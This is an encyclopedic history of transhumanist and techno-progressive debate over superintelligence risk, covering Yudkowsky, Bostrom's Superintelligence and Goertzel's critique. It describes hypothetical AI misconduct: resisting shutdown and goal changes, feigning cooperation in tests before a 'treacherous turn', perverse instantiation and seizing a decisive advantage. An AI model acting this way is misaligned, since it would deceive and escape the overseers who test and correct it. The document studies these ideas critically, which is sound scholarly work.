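# Existential risk from superintelligence in techno-progressive and transhumanist debate, 2014–2026

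## Who the techno-progressives are and how superintelligence entered their discussion

Techno-progressivism is the view that technology liberates people when democratic institutions regulate it and share its costs, risks and benefits fairly. Transhumanism is the movement for using technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The two share members, a think tank and a long argument. Since the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, people in both camps have disputed whether artificial intelligence could escape human control and destroy humanity, and what governments and companies should do about it. Some of them want superintelligent AI soon, while others want it banned. Some critics think the question distracts from harm that AI already does.

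The debate concerns the existential risk from superintelligence, a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. It covers any event that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. An unbreakable tyranny would therefore count even if billions of people lived on under it. The size of the loss depends on how much potential one thinks there was, so a transhumanist, who expects people to become far more capable, will put it higher than most.

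### Two movements that overlap

Transhumanism is much older than techno-progressivism. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier (2024) begin their history of its political ideas with two left-wing British scientists of the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who held that humanity had to abolish capitalism as a step towards remaking itself. During and after the Cold War, liberals and libertarians came to dominate transhumanism, its centre moved from Britain to the United States, and transhumanists began to place their hopes in computing and AI as well as genetics.

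The movement's view of the mind explains why opponents of ageing also took an interest in thinking machines. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) identifies the movement's core as the claim that the mind can be reduced to biochemistry, and then further to information. If that is right, a computer could hold a mind, whether engineers copied it from a person or wrote it from scratch, and superintelligent machines and enhanced humans would be related kinds of mind.

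Techno-progressives hold that new knowledge and powers count as progress only when they come with a just distribution of costs, risks and benefits. They also hold that democracy and fairness are not enough without the science to support them. One early use of the term, in libertarian transhumanist writing of 1999, meant removing all political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on the self, nearly the opposite of its present meaning. Dale Carrico, a critic of organised transhumanism, gave it the democratic meaning in essays of 2004 and 2005.

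A person can hold either view without the other. A campaigner for open-source software may want technology under democratic control and have no interest in living to 200, while many transhumanists have wanted a much longer life and no state. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how the sociologist James Hughes classified these positions. Hughes added a third axis, biopolitics, to the usual axes of economic and cultural politics. Transhumanists are at one end, and "bioconservatives", who oppose using technology to expand human capacities, are at the other. The libertarians of the early 1990s combined transhumanist biopolitics with laissez-faire economics. Hughes combined the same biopolitics with social democracy and called the result "democratic transhumanism" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Unlike the libertarians, he wanted the state to regulate new technologies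 for safety and ensure that their benefits reach everybody, not only people who are rich or technically adept.

Writers disagree about how much room such a movement has for alarm. Max More, the philosopher who first defined transhumanism in its modern sense, later called it partly a study of the "promises, and potential dangers" of enhancement. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects that this understates the faith involved, because an inquiry that found the dangers greater than the benefits would go against the ideology. Bostrom complicates that objection, because he put extinction on the movement's agenda and still went on advocating enhancement. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* gives a description that fits better. It calls transhumanism "schismatic" and says that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil contradict More's core tenets but are more influential than he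 is.

### The intelligence explosion and the Extropians

The idea that machines might suddenly overtake people came from outside transhumanism. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom leaves out that condition when he quotes the passage in his history.

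The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity, meaning a point at which self-improving intelligence makes further change too fast to foresee. In *The Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. In the abstract, he then asks whether anyone can avoid such progress and, if not, whether anyone can guide it. Worry was part of the idea from early on, but the attention transhumanists paid to it varied over the next twenty years.

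Max More and Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute, which Nick Bostrom dates to 1992. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. More's principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", a term for the order that free markets produce without a planner. According to Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, some Extropians wanted private police, private money and a free society, at sea for the time being and later in space, beyond the reach of any state. More later played down the libertarian element and replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society".

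The institute's mailing list mattered more than its conferences. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney. Bostrom, who knew this community first-hand, says that the quality of such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best discussions were well ahead of anything in print.

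### Yudkowsky's doubling argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who soon became a regular in these circles, wrote "Staring into the Singularity" as a teenager in 1996 and kept revising it. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) still opens with the same question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AI programs running on those computers do the research?

Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the first steps of Yudkowsky's answer. Computing speed doubles every two years, but only because people work on it, so the doubling takes two years *of work*. If programs do the work, those two years are measured as the programs experience them, in what Yudkowsky called subjective years.

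Now start the clock when programs first match human researchers. They need two calendar years for the first doubling, as humans did. After it they run twice as fast and get through two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next one three months, and so on. The intervals form a geometric series:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, computers are 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. The tenth doubling makes them 1,024 times as fast and comes roughly a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. At the old rate of one doubling every two years, they would be only four times as fast after four years. Taken literally, the series ends in infinite speed, which is physically impossible, but the argument depends only on an enormous amount of change happening in the last few weeks.

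This argument assumes that research speed scales with computing speed. Suppose instead that each doubling of computing speed multiplies research speed by some factor *r*. The intervals are then 2, 2/*r*, 2/*r*² and so on, which add up to 2*r*/(*r* − 1) years. With *r* = 2, the total is Yudkowsky's four years. With *r* = 1.1, where faster computers help only a little, it is twenty-two years. With *r* = 1, the sum has no limit and computing speed keeps doubling every two years. So the assumption can be weakened a fair amount and still lead to an explosion, though it may come decades later.

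Two other changes weaken the argument more. First, the series is based on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each one takes twice as much work as the one before, because engineers have used up the easy ideas, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed and every doubling takes two years again. Second, some steps take time that faster thinking can't reduce. If building and testing a new generation of chips takes at least three months however clever the designer, no interval can shrink below three months and the sum grows forever. There would then be no singularity, although change would still be fast by any ordinary standard.

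Yudkowsky himself revisited the assumption in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had only computers from 1998, and how much they would speed up if they had sealed boxes containing computers from 2018. He thought it "way off base" to expect progress to collapse to the 1998 level in the first case. This is evidence against research speed being simply proportional to computing speed, at least for human engineers who use computers as tools. The evidence is weaker when the researchers themselves run on the chips, because a faster chip then speeds up their thinking as well as their calculations.

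A different objection, published on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), concerns the step from speed to intelligence. Over more than thirty years, the computing power behind chess programs and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' playing strength rose in a nearly straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players. This is a good reason not to read "a thousand times faster" as "a thousand times smarter", but it depends heavily on the choice of scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means that the stronger player should win about 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by nearly 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in the odds of winning. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence that could settle the matter.

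### From wanting the singularity to fearing it

In 1998 Bostrom published "How Long Before Superintelligence?". Like books of the period by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, it gave reasons to take seriously the prospect of human-level AI in the first half of the twenty-first century. Early that year he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. They wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views that academics could respect, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in the earlier groups. By 2005, according to Bostrom, it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and Hughes, its elected secretary, had done much of the organising.

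The doubling argument does not address the machines' goals. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) laid out the technologies, resources and actions "required to reach the Singularity" and proposed an institution to bring it about. Judging by its opening, the machines' goals were not its main concern either. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000. In a note he then added to the plan, Yudkowsky called much of it obsolete, but for practical reasons. For example, the institute might not need to start a whole AI industry, and it did not intend to develop its software as open source.

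The deeper break came soon after. On his website, Yudkowsky describes everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", and he gives an argument that largely explains why. A mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original goals, because it judges any proposed change by its present goals, and replacing those would usually mean that they go unmet. If that holds, the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may determine the whole future of intelligent life from Earth.

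According to the argument from goal preservation, a machine that redesigns itself becomes more intelligent but keeps its original goals. Enthusiasts therefore can't assume that a mind clever enough to redesign itself would also be wise enough to correct any bad goals it began with. Combined with the doubling argument, this gives them a reason to fear rapid progress instead of welcoming it, because a machine that goes from human level to far beyond it within a few years leaves its makers very little time to notice a mistake.

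Yudkowsky also thought the right goals would be hard to write down. According to Bostrom, by 2004 he was arguing that simple rules such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would have deadly unintended consequences. He proposed that programmers set up the machine's starting conditions, instead of listing goals, so that it would work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect, and then act on that. The problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct agree with what humans intend or value is now called alignment. Yudkowsky remained a transhumanist, and he feared superintelligence because he still believed in its power.

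The website labels his early claims "obsolete" as a group, so it does not show which he dropped first or what prompted him. It is clear enough, though, that he moved from a plan for reaching superintelligence to a theory of what must be true of the machine before anyone reaches it.

### Existential risk and the proactionary principle

Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" made the fear respectable. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The paper gave the definition above and listed the most likely ways for humanity to end, ranking dangers from superintelligence and nanotechnology high. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged humanity to give up developing AI, nanotechnology and genetics altogether. Several people had answered that a ban was unrealistic, would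 sacrifice great benefits and might drive the work underground or to less careful countries. Bostrom took the dangers Joy described seriously but did not adopt his proposal to give up the technologies.

Bostrom's reasoning was political as well as technical. In Bell and Taillandier's account, he argued that people have learned to handle wars and natural disasters through long experience, but cannot learn from a catastrophe that destroys the species. Markets will not provide protection, because preventing extinction earns nobody a profit in the present, so states have to coordinate. Bostrom even held that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual moral objection to violating a country's sovereignty. An Extropian of 1991 could have accepted almost none of this, while Hughes's social democrats could agree with much more of it, at least on the need for public institutions.

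More's side of the movement produced its own rule about risk in 2004, in response to debate over biotechnology rather than AI. Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) announced a "Vital Progress Summit" to answer President George W. Bush's bioethics council, whose report *Beyond Therapy* was sceptical of enhancement. The summit was also aimed at the precautionary principle. More quotes the Wingspread Declaration's version of the principle, which requires precautions against a threatened harm even before science has established the cause, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

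More reversed this. The first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. The regulator must count the losses a restriction causes, including forgone benefits, and keep any measure in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. The draft lists faults in the precautionary principle, including that its users imagine the worst case for acting and no bad case for refraining. More argues that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), version 1.2, adds a duty to revisit decisions later and requires decision makers to count the losses from restrictions "as fully as direct effects". *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* (2008) is sharper in tone and describes the precautionary principle as "riddled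 with fatal weaknesses".

More's rules conflict when applied to superintelligence. They rank known threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, which in 2004 put a machine that nobody could build near the bottom of the list. But they also rank danger to human life above danger to other species, and irreversible harm above temporary harm, which would put human extinction at the top. More permits restriction where a harm has "both significant probability and severity". Extinction is clearly severe, so the case for restriction depends largely on how probable it is, and More places the burden of proving that on the people who are worried.

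More wanted people to learn "by acting", trying things and then repairing the damage, which is at least a workable policy for pesticides or modified crops. Bostrom's point about existential risk was that nobody would be left to do the repairs. Anyone who accepts that premise cannot use More's method for superintelligence, however well it works for other technologies. Those who doubt it will think Bostrom is doing what More complained of when he imagines the worst case for going ahead and assumes that holding back is safe.

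In the same year Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank for the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities. It became the main home of techno-progressive transhumanism. In 2005 Bostrom also became director of the new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The larger movement took up his concern too. The March 2009 text of the Transhumanist Declaration lists reducing existential risks among the "urgent priorities" that deserve heavy funding, alongside preserving life and health. In 2014 several transhumanist organisations signed a Technoprogressive Declaration. When *Superintelligence* came out that year, its readers in these circles had been arguing about the subject for well over a decade.

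### Taillandier's history of the shift

Apolline Taillandier, a political theorist and historian, has studied this change more closely than most. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* examines libertarian, liberal and conservative pictures of the posthuman future. Some centre on revolutionary change, some on gradual improvement through the ethical use of enhancement, and some on reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation last. "Conservative" suits people whose first aim is to prevent irreversible harm, though it is a surprising word for people who expect superintelligent machines.

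Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, works from mainly American sources from the 1960s onward, about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She distinguishes three kinds of posthuman future, and with them three ideas of who or what makes history:

- In the Promethean future, individuals remake themselves through technology, and nothing limits their liberty to do so. More's "self-transformation" is an easy match.
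- The spontaneous future comes out of the market, which orders knowledge that no planner could gather. This is the Extropians' "spontaneous order".
- In the scalar future, someone adds up the interests of individuals rationally over the long term. Bostrom's work on existential risk, with its concern for people who may live far in the future, seems to belong here.

Taillandier reads all three as "liberal" and places them in the crisis and remaking of liberalism after the Second World War. On this account, More and Bostrom disagreed about who should steer technological development as well as about how optimistic to be. Someone who trusts individuals or markets will see a call for global coordination as a threat in itself.

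Texts are good evidence for this sort of claim because they can establish when an idea appears, what political vocabulary comes with it and how one writer reworks another. They are weaker evidence of how many people agreed, since a few vocal authors can make a movement seem to have changed its views when most of its members have not. In their joint article, Bell and Taillandier use published writings, the papers of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary and the digital archive of the Extropians list, and they build each period around two prominent thinkers. They say that they do not claim to be exhaustive, that they deal with Britain and the United States, and that every writer in their corpus is a man. No study of this kind can settle whether superintelligence is dangerous, because a fear can have a traceable political history and still be correct.

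The texts also leave open why advocates turned to safety. In a working paper on effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based philanthropy, Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, offers a rival reading in which the turn was strategic. On this view, advocates replaced transhumanism's optimism with an emphasis on existential risk while still calling for the same technologies to be created. Bostrom did want both the safeguards and the superintelligence, but so would someone who sincerely thought the technology both immensely valuable and immensely dangerous. Telling strategy from conviction would require letters, minutes or funding decisions in which people discuss the change as a tactic.

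The dates are also a reason to be careful with the word "shift." Bostrom published on existential risk in 2002. More drafted the proactionary principle, the expansive wing's best-known rule, in 2004 and was still revising it in 2005. The fearful wing already had its vocabulary by 2004, and neither wing persuaded the other.

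## Bostrom's Superintelligence and its first transhumanist critics, 2014–2015

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Most of its ideas had circulated on mailing lists and in journals for years. Bostrom combined them into one long argument that people outside those circles could follow and criticize. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he explains that he wanted to draw attention to the idea that success in AI research would arguably be the most important event in human history and might carry an existential risk. He also wanted to make enough progress on the problem that others could see specific research projects to take up.

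A magazine profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, called Bostrom "arguably the leading transhumanist philosopher today", so transhumanists who disliked *Superintelligence* were criticising a fellow transhumanist. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems, and the sociologist Steve Fuller both published criticism of the book in 2015 through the IEET, the think tank that Bostrom had helped to found.

### How the book's argument runs

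Bostrom starts from the relation between intelligence and goals. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He had already defended the "orthogonality thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

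Bostrom argues that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, though his thesis leaves open which goals real machines will have. Many people object that a mind far wiser than ours would see that it is pointless to spend eternity counting grains of sand. Bostrom replies that even if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man could still plan brilliantly, and planning is what gives an agent its influence on the world.

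Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different final goals often call for the same intermediate steps. An agent that continues to exist can keep working on its goal, so it has a reason to stop anyone shutting it down, even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to protect its present goals, as Yudkowsky had argued. Bostrom's book also lists greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, all of which help with nearly any goal. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), locates the danger in the "good tricks" of means-end reasoning that an AI would stumble upon and that are not benign. Such steps could bring an AI into conflict with people, who own the resources and can shut it down.

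None of this would matter much if engineers had decades to watch a machine improve and correct it as it went. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, thinks the step from human-level AI to superintelligence may be short, and says that the train might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". He writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

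Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Optimisation power grows slowly while people do the work, but once the system does most of its own design work, optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows faster still. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, however, there is no explosion. Yudkowsky's doubling argument had the same weak point.

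In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give another reason to expect a sudden change, which they call computing overhang. By the time somebody writes the right software, there may already be enough hardware to run a great many copies of it, or to run one copy very fast.

The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage a head start gives. If the capability of the leading projects doubles every ten years, a project six months ahead of its rival is about 3.5% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable. Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". The publisher's description of his book *Superintelligence* compares our position to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

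Bostrom describes how testing might fail as a safeguard, in a scenario given in full in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill innocent people, and engineers find that smarter systems make fewer such mistakes. After years of solid data, everyone has learned that smarter means safer. A team then tests a general AI in a sealed environment, sees it cooperate, and lets it out. The lesson was true of weak systems, but a machine clever enough to understand its position has a reason to cooperate while people can still stop it, whatever its goals are, and to stop pretending when they can't. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". If he is right, engineers can learn very little from good behaviour in a test, since a friendly machine and a patient hostile one would both pass.

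### The paperclip example

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), Bostrom devised it to show that people wrongly picture superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd, odd but recognisably human.

The paperclip example uses every step of the argument. As the machine grows more intelligent, it gets better at making paperclips, but nothing in that process makes it question the goal. Switching it off or giving it a new goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent both. It can use iron, energy and factories, and eventually everything else on Earth, including people, even though it does not hate them. While it is weak, it runs the paperclip business very well and its owners are happy with it. It then improves itself faster than they can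 follow, and once it has a decisive lead nobody can stop it.

Bostrom chose this goal because he thinks it would be easier to build an AI that wants to make paperclips than one with anything resembling human values, since programmers can write down what a paperclip is. Sensible-sounding goals can go wrong as well. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. If the programmers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine does what the words say in a way that nobody wanted.

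### Musk, Hawking and Gates

The book became a bestseller, which is unusual for dense philosophy about a hypothetical machine. It came out at a good time. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, a 2014 interview, notes that Google had just bought the AI company DeepMind and set up a safety and ethics board for it, and that Facebook had opened its own AI laboratory. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, had tweeted his concern that same month. In October he compared building AI to "summoning the demon". The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in December that AI could end mankind, and in January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

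The three men added no evidence, but they made it respectable to ask the question in a newspaper. Musk also gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research into keeping AI beneficial. In his review, Goertzel (2015) calls that donation a fairly direct result of Bostrom's book, and he suspects the book was also behind the alarm of all three. He repeats a remark by Peter Norvig of Google that people had gone very suddenly from outrage at the failure of AI research to outrage at its possible success.

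Alarm about superintelligence did not follow the political lines of older transhumanist disputes. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, found Bostrom's case cogent, although the magazine's readers might be expected to side with the Extropians.

### What Goertzel accepts

Goertzel was working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as humans. He expected AGI within one or two decades, sooner than most of the experts Bostrom cites. Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, and Goertzel expected a considerably shorter gap between the two. He had also organised a conference with Bostrom at Oxford in 2012. His review is long, friendly in places and very rude in others.

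He credits Yudkowsky with having stated all the book's big ideas earlier and more bluntly, and treats the two men as holding one position. Goertzel sums it up, "a bit crudely" as he admits, in six tenets:

1. Known physics very likely permits superintelligence.
2. A very likely way to get there is to build machines that can improve themselves.
3. People will usually find it very hard to predict where such a machine will end up.
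4. If a human-level AI starts with goals friendly to humans and can rewrite itself freely, it will probably stop pursuing those goals in the end.
5. A superintelligence that rewrites itself will most likely have goals that fit poorly with human values.
6. This would quite likely end the human race, because the machine would care about people no more than builders care about the ants under a construction site.

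He tends to agree with the first four, partly with the fifth, and "not so much" with the sixth. He points out that this puts him much closer to Bostrom than to most people, who would stop at the first or second.

The fourth tenet does not belong in a summary of Bostrom, who holds nearly the reverse. *The Superintelligent Will* argues that a capable agent has a standing reason to keep its final goals. Bostrom allows that an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, because it already wants to become more compassionate, or because part of a goal takes more resources to store than its likely usefulness justifies. Usually, though, he expects the machine to keep its original goals, whereas Goertzel expects it to outgrow them. Bostrom's worry is that the machine's makers will have chosen those goals badly.

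Engineers who give an AI the right goals at the start might solve the problem for good if Bostrom is correct, but would only delay it if Goertzel is.

### A possible catastrophe or a likely one

Goertzel accuses Bostrom of proving that a catastrophe is possible and then writing as though he had shown it to be likely. The orthogonality thesis is about what could happen "in principle". Goertzel replies that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. Bostrom writes that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would probably pursue the convergent goals. Goertzel asks whether that means 10% of them or 0.01%, and says that nobody knows enough to answer.

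Goertzel also objects to the book's tone. Bostrom titles one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" but writes no companion chapter on utopia. In a passage about a very fast takeoff, Bostrom says that the game may be lost before anybody notices anything unusual. Goertzel asks what game Bostrom means and why the new mind has to be on the opposing side.

Yudkowsky's colleagues liked to say that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel is willing to believe that, but he argues that engineers do not draw minds at random. They build them for a purpose, teach them and work alongside them, and whatever those minds later become will develop from that starting point. So the share of possible minds that would be dangerous is poor evidence of the share of actual ones that would be.

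Bostrom answers this objection better than Goertzel allows. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, he says that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, he says that the risk would deserve the utmost seriousness even if we knew its probability to be only "moderately small". He also thinks the outcome is somewhat more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad than anything in between, which is not a prediction of doom.

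Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the book's argument premise by premise and takes its central thesis to be that existential catastrophe is a plausible "default" outcome of an intelligence explosion. A default is what happens if nobody takes special care. People may well take care, so the thesis is compatible with a good chance of survival. But readers could understandably take "doom is the default" as a forecast, and Goertzel is right that Bostrom chose the word "default".

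Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophe requires four things: the machine has goals hostile or indifferent to us, it seeks power to pursue them, it improves very fast, and it gains a decisive lead. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, puts the risk of catastrophe at about 41%, while someone who gives each 50% puts it at about 6%. A modest disagreement at every step produces a large one about the overall risk, and no experiment in 2015 could have settled any of the steps. Yet even 6% is the sort of "moderately small" probability that Bostrom says is enough.

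Goertzel anticipates that Bostrom might argue that the size of the potential loss justifies extreme measures even if its probability is low. He answers that other technologies, such as engineered germs, also carry risks and that AGI could protect people from them, so delaying it could also lead to deaths. Comparing these risks requires probabilities that he admits he can't supply either. He acknowledges that his belief that AGI will do more good than harm rests on intuition, so he has no stronger grounds for his estimate than Bostrom has for his.

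### Machines that maximise a reward

Goertzel also objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistake the faults of one kind of design for faults of AI in general. They picture a reward-maximiser, a system that always picks the action it expects to score highest. Perverse instantiation is a danger with such a system because it can exploit any gap between the score and what people meant. Goertzel considers an AI that absorbs complicated human values by living among people, as children do. He concedes that it could still learn the wrong lessons, but says it would not be looking for loopholes in the wording of its goal.

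Goertzel is also suspicious of the convergent goals. He sees survival, self-protection and power as what evolved animals want, and compares Bostrom to a dog who supposes that all future super-dogs will live for sex, meat and running around in fields. Bostrom had already answered this objection. He avoids the word "drive", the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's term for the same idea, because it suggests an animal urge. He compares pursuing these goals to filling in a tax return. Nobody has a drive to do that, but people with all sorts of aims do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of everything else.

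Goertzel's more interesting argument is that AIs that try to preserve their identity and goals should lose a struggle for power to AIs that don't. An AI that can build any successor has more designs to choose from than one that can build only successors that share its identity and goals, so it will probably build the stronger successor.

Bostrom agrees with Goertzel about identity. Software can copy itself and swap bodies, memories and skills, so he expects an advanced program to care about its final goals and little about any particular version of itself. On goals, Goertzel may have found a real exception. If competition is fierce enough, the winners may be systems that kept no fixed goal and built whatever was strongest. That seems little comfort to people, since a process that rewards only power is no safer for bystanders than a paperclip maximizer. Goertzel himself doubts that such a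 contest will take place.

### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel prefers the alternative proposed by David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. AI researchers commonly define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that this definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an existing environment for it to explore, and a goal that somebody has supplied. They want to explain how an agent comes to have a problem to solve.

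Weinbaum and Veitas also argue that a more general goal cannot repair the definition. A "universal goal" that covered every possible aim would be absurd, because any action that served some of those aims would damage others. An agent has to acquire a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and it may acquire one gradually. The two therefore treat intelligence as the process in which agents, their boundaries and their goals take shape, and they see this process in evolution, growing brains, beehives and human societies. Many different parts interact, settle their differences locally and form larger groups that coordinate better, without anyone setting the direction in advance.

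Goertzel thinks this is much more realistic. People's goals shift constantly and have only a limited influence on what they do. As children grow up, they become interested in different things as well as better at achieving what they wanted at the age of three. An AI locked into its first goals could not develop in this sense. Weaver told him that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other", which directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

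If that is true, the paperclip machine is unlikely, because a mind whose interests grow with its abilities would probably not become vastly intelligent and still want only paperclips. But this is a claim about how real minds develop, and Goertzel supports it with analogies to children and evolution. He has no experiment in which an artificial system gave up a trivial goal as it became more capable. His own OpenCog had explicit goals written into it, and he calls it far more goal-driven than any human.

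The rest of the risk remains under this theory. A machine that revises its goals can move them away from ours. This is roughly the fourth tenet, which Goertzel accepts. Temporary goals can also cause trouble, since an AI with a goal that lasts only until next year has a reason to resist shutdown until then. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves say that their idea "precedes and complements" the ordinary concept of intelligence. Once the process has produced an agent with goals, the ordinary concept applies again, and so does Bostrom's reasoning about means and ends.

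Goertzel's favourite example of an open-ended process is evolution, which he himself calls "extremely cruel and wasteful" and which replaced the dinosaurs with mammals. He answers the worry that superintelligence could likewise make humans obsolete by pointing out that humans have not made ants obsolete. That is true of ants as a group, but people still destroy individual colonies when they build.

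The theory also makes an engineer's job harder, because without a fixed goal there is less to check. Goertzel gives up on proving that a system will keep its goals and asks instead how people can take part in the growth of the next kinds of mind. His most practical suggestion is to build AIs that are cooperative by nature and open to feedback, because they would be less likely to interpret their instructions in a grotesque way. This might well reduce the risk, but a designer could aim for cooperative AIs without the theory of open-ended intelligence. It would also be hard to rule out a treacherous turn, since an AI that planned to turn on people once it was strong enough would also cooperate until then. Goertzel thinks researchers could study that problem by looking for treacherous turns in AIs well below the human level, but Bostrom's account suggests that AIs that weak would still behave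 well.

### Who gets to build it

Goertzel objects most strongly to Bostrom's remedy. He quotes Bostrom's description of what an international project to build safe superintelligence might require. The project could not be an open academic collaboration. Its scientists might have to live in isolation, with a single supervised channel to the outside world, and better lie detectors and surveillance might one day make the security good enough. Elsewhere Bostrom says that a project could be sponsored by all of humanity, represented for instance by the United Nations General Assembly, and still employ only one scientist.

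Goertzel calls this vanguardism, the belief that only a small, exceptionally rational group can be trusted with the work. He traces it to the early Singularity Institute, where by his account the informal plan was to gather brilliant people to build a friendly AI in secret and save the world with it. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer on technology, told him that Bostrom's scenario was "the highway to tyranny". Tsegaye thought that whoever has guns and money would control the few who control the AI, and that the machines would then destroy the majority on behalf of the few.

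Bostrom separates setting the project's aims from doing its technical work, which his critics treat as one. Many people could have a say in the aims while very few do the technical work, as happens with a vaccine or a central bank. This matters to a techno-progressive because democratic control is about who sets the aims. But the quoted passages don't explain how the General Assembly would find out whether the isolated scientist was following its wishes. Tsegaye's question about who controls the few needs a better answer than lie detectors. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo later made a broader complaint of the same kind in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), saying that writers on the subject had treated the danger as a technical problem and left out the economic and political system.

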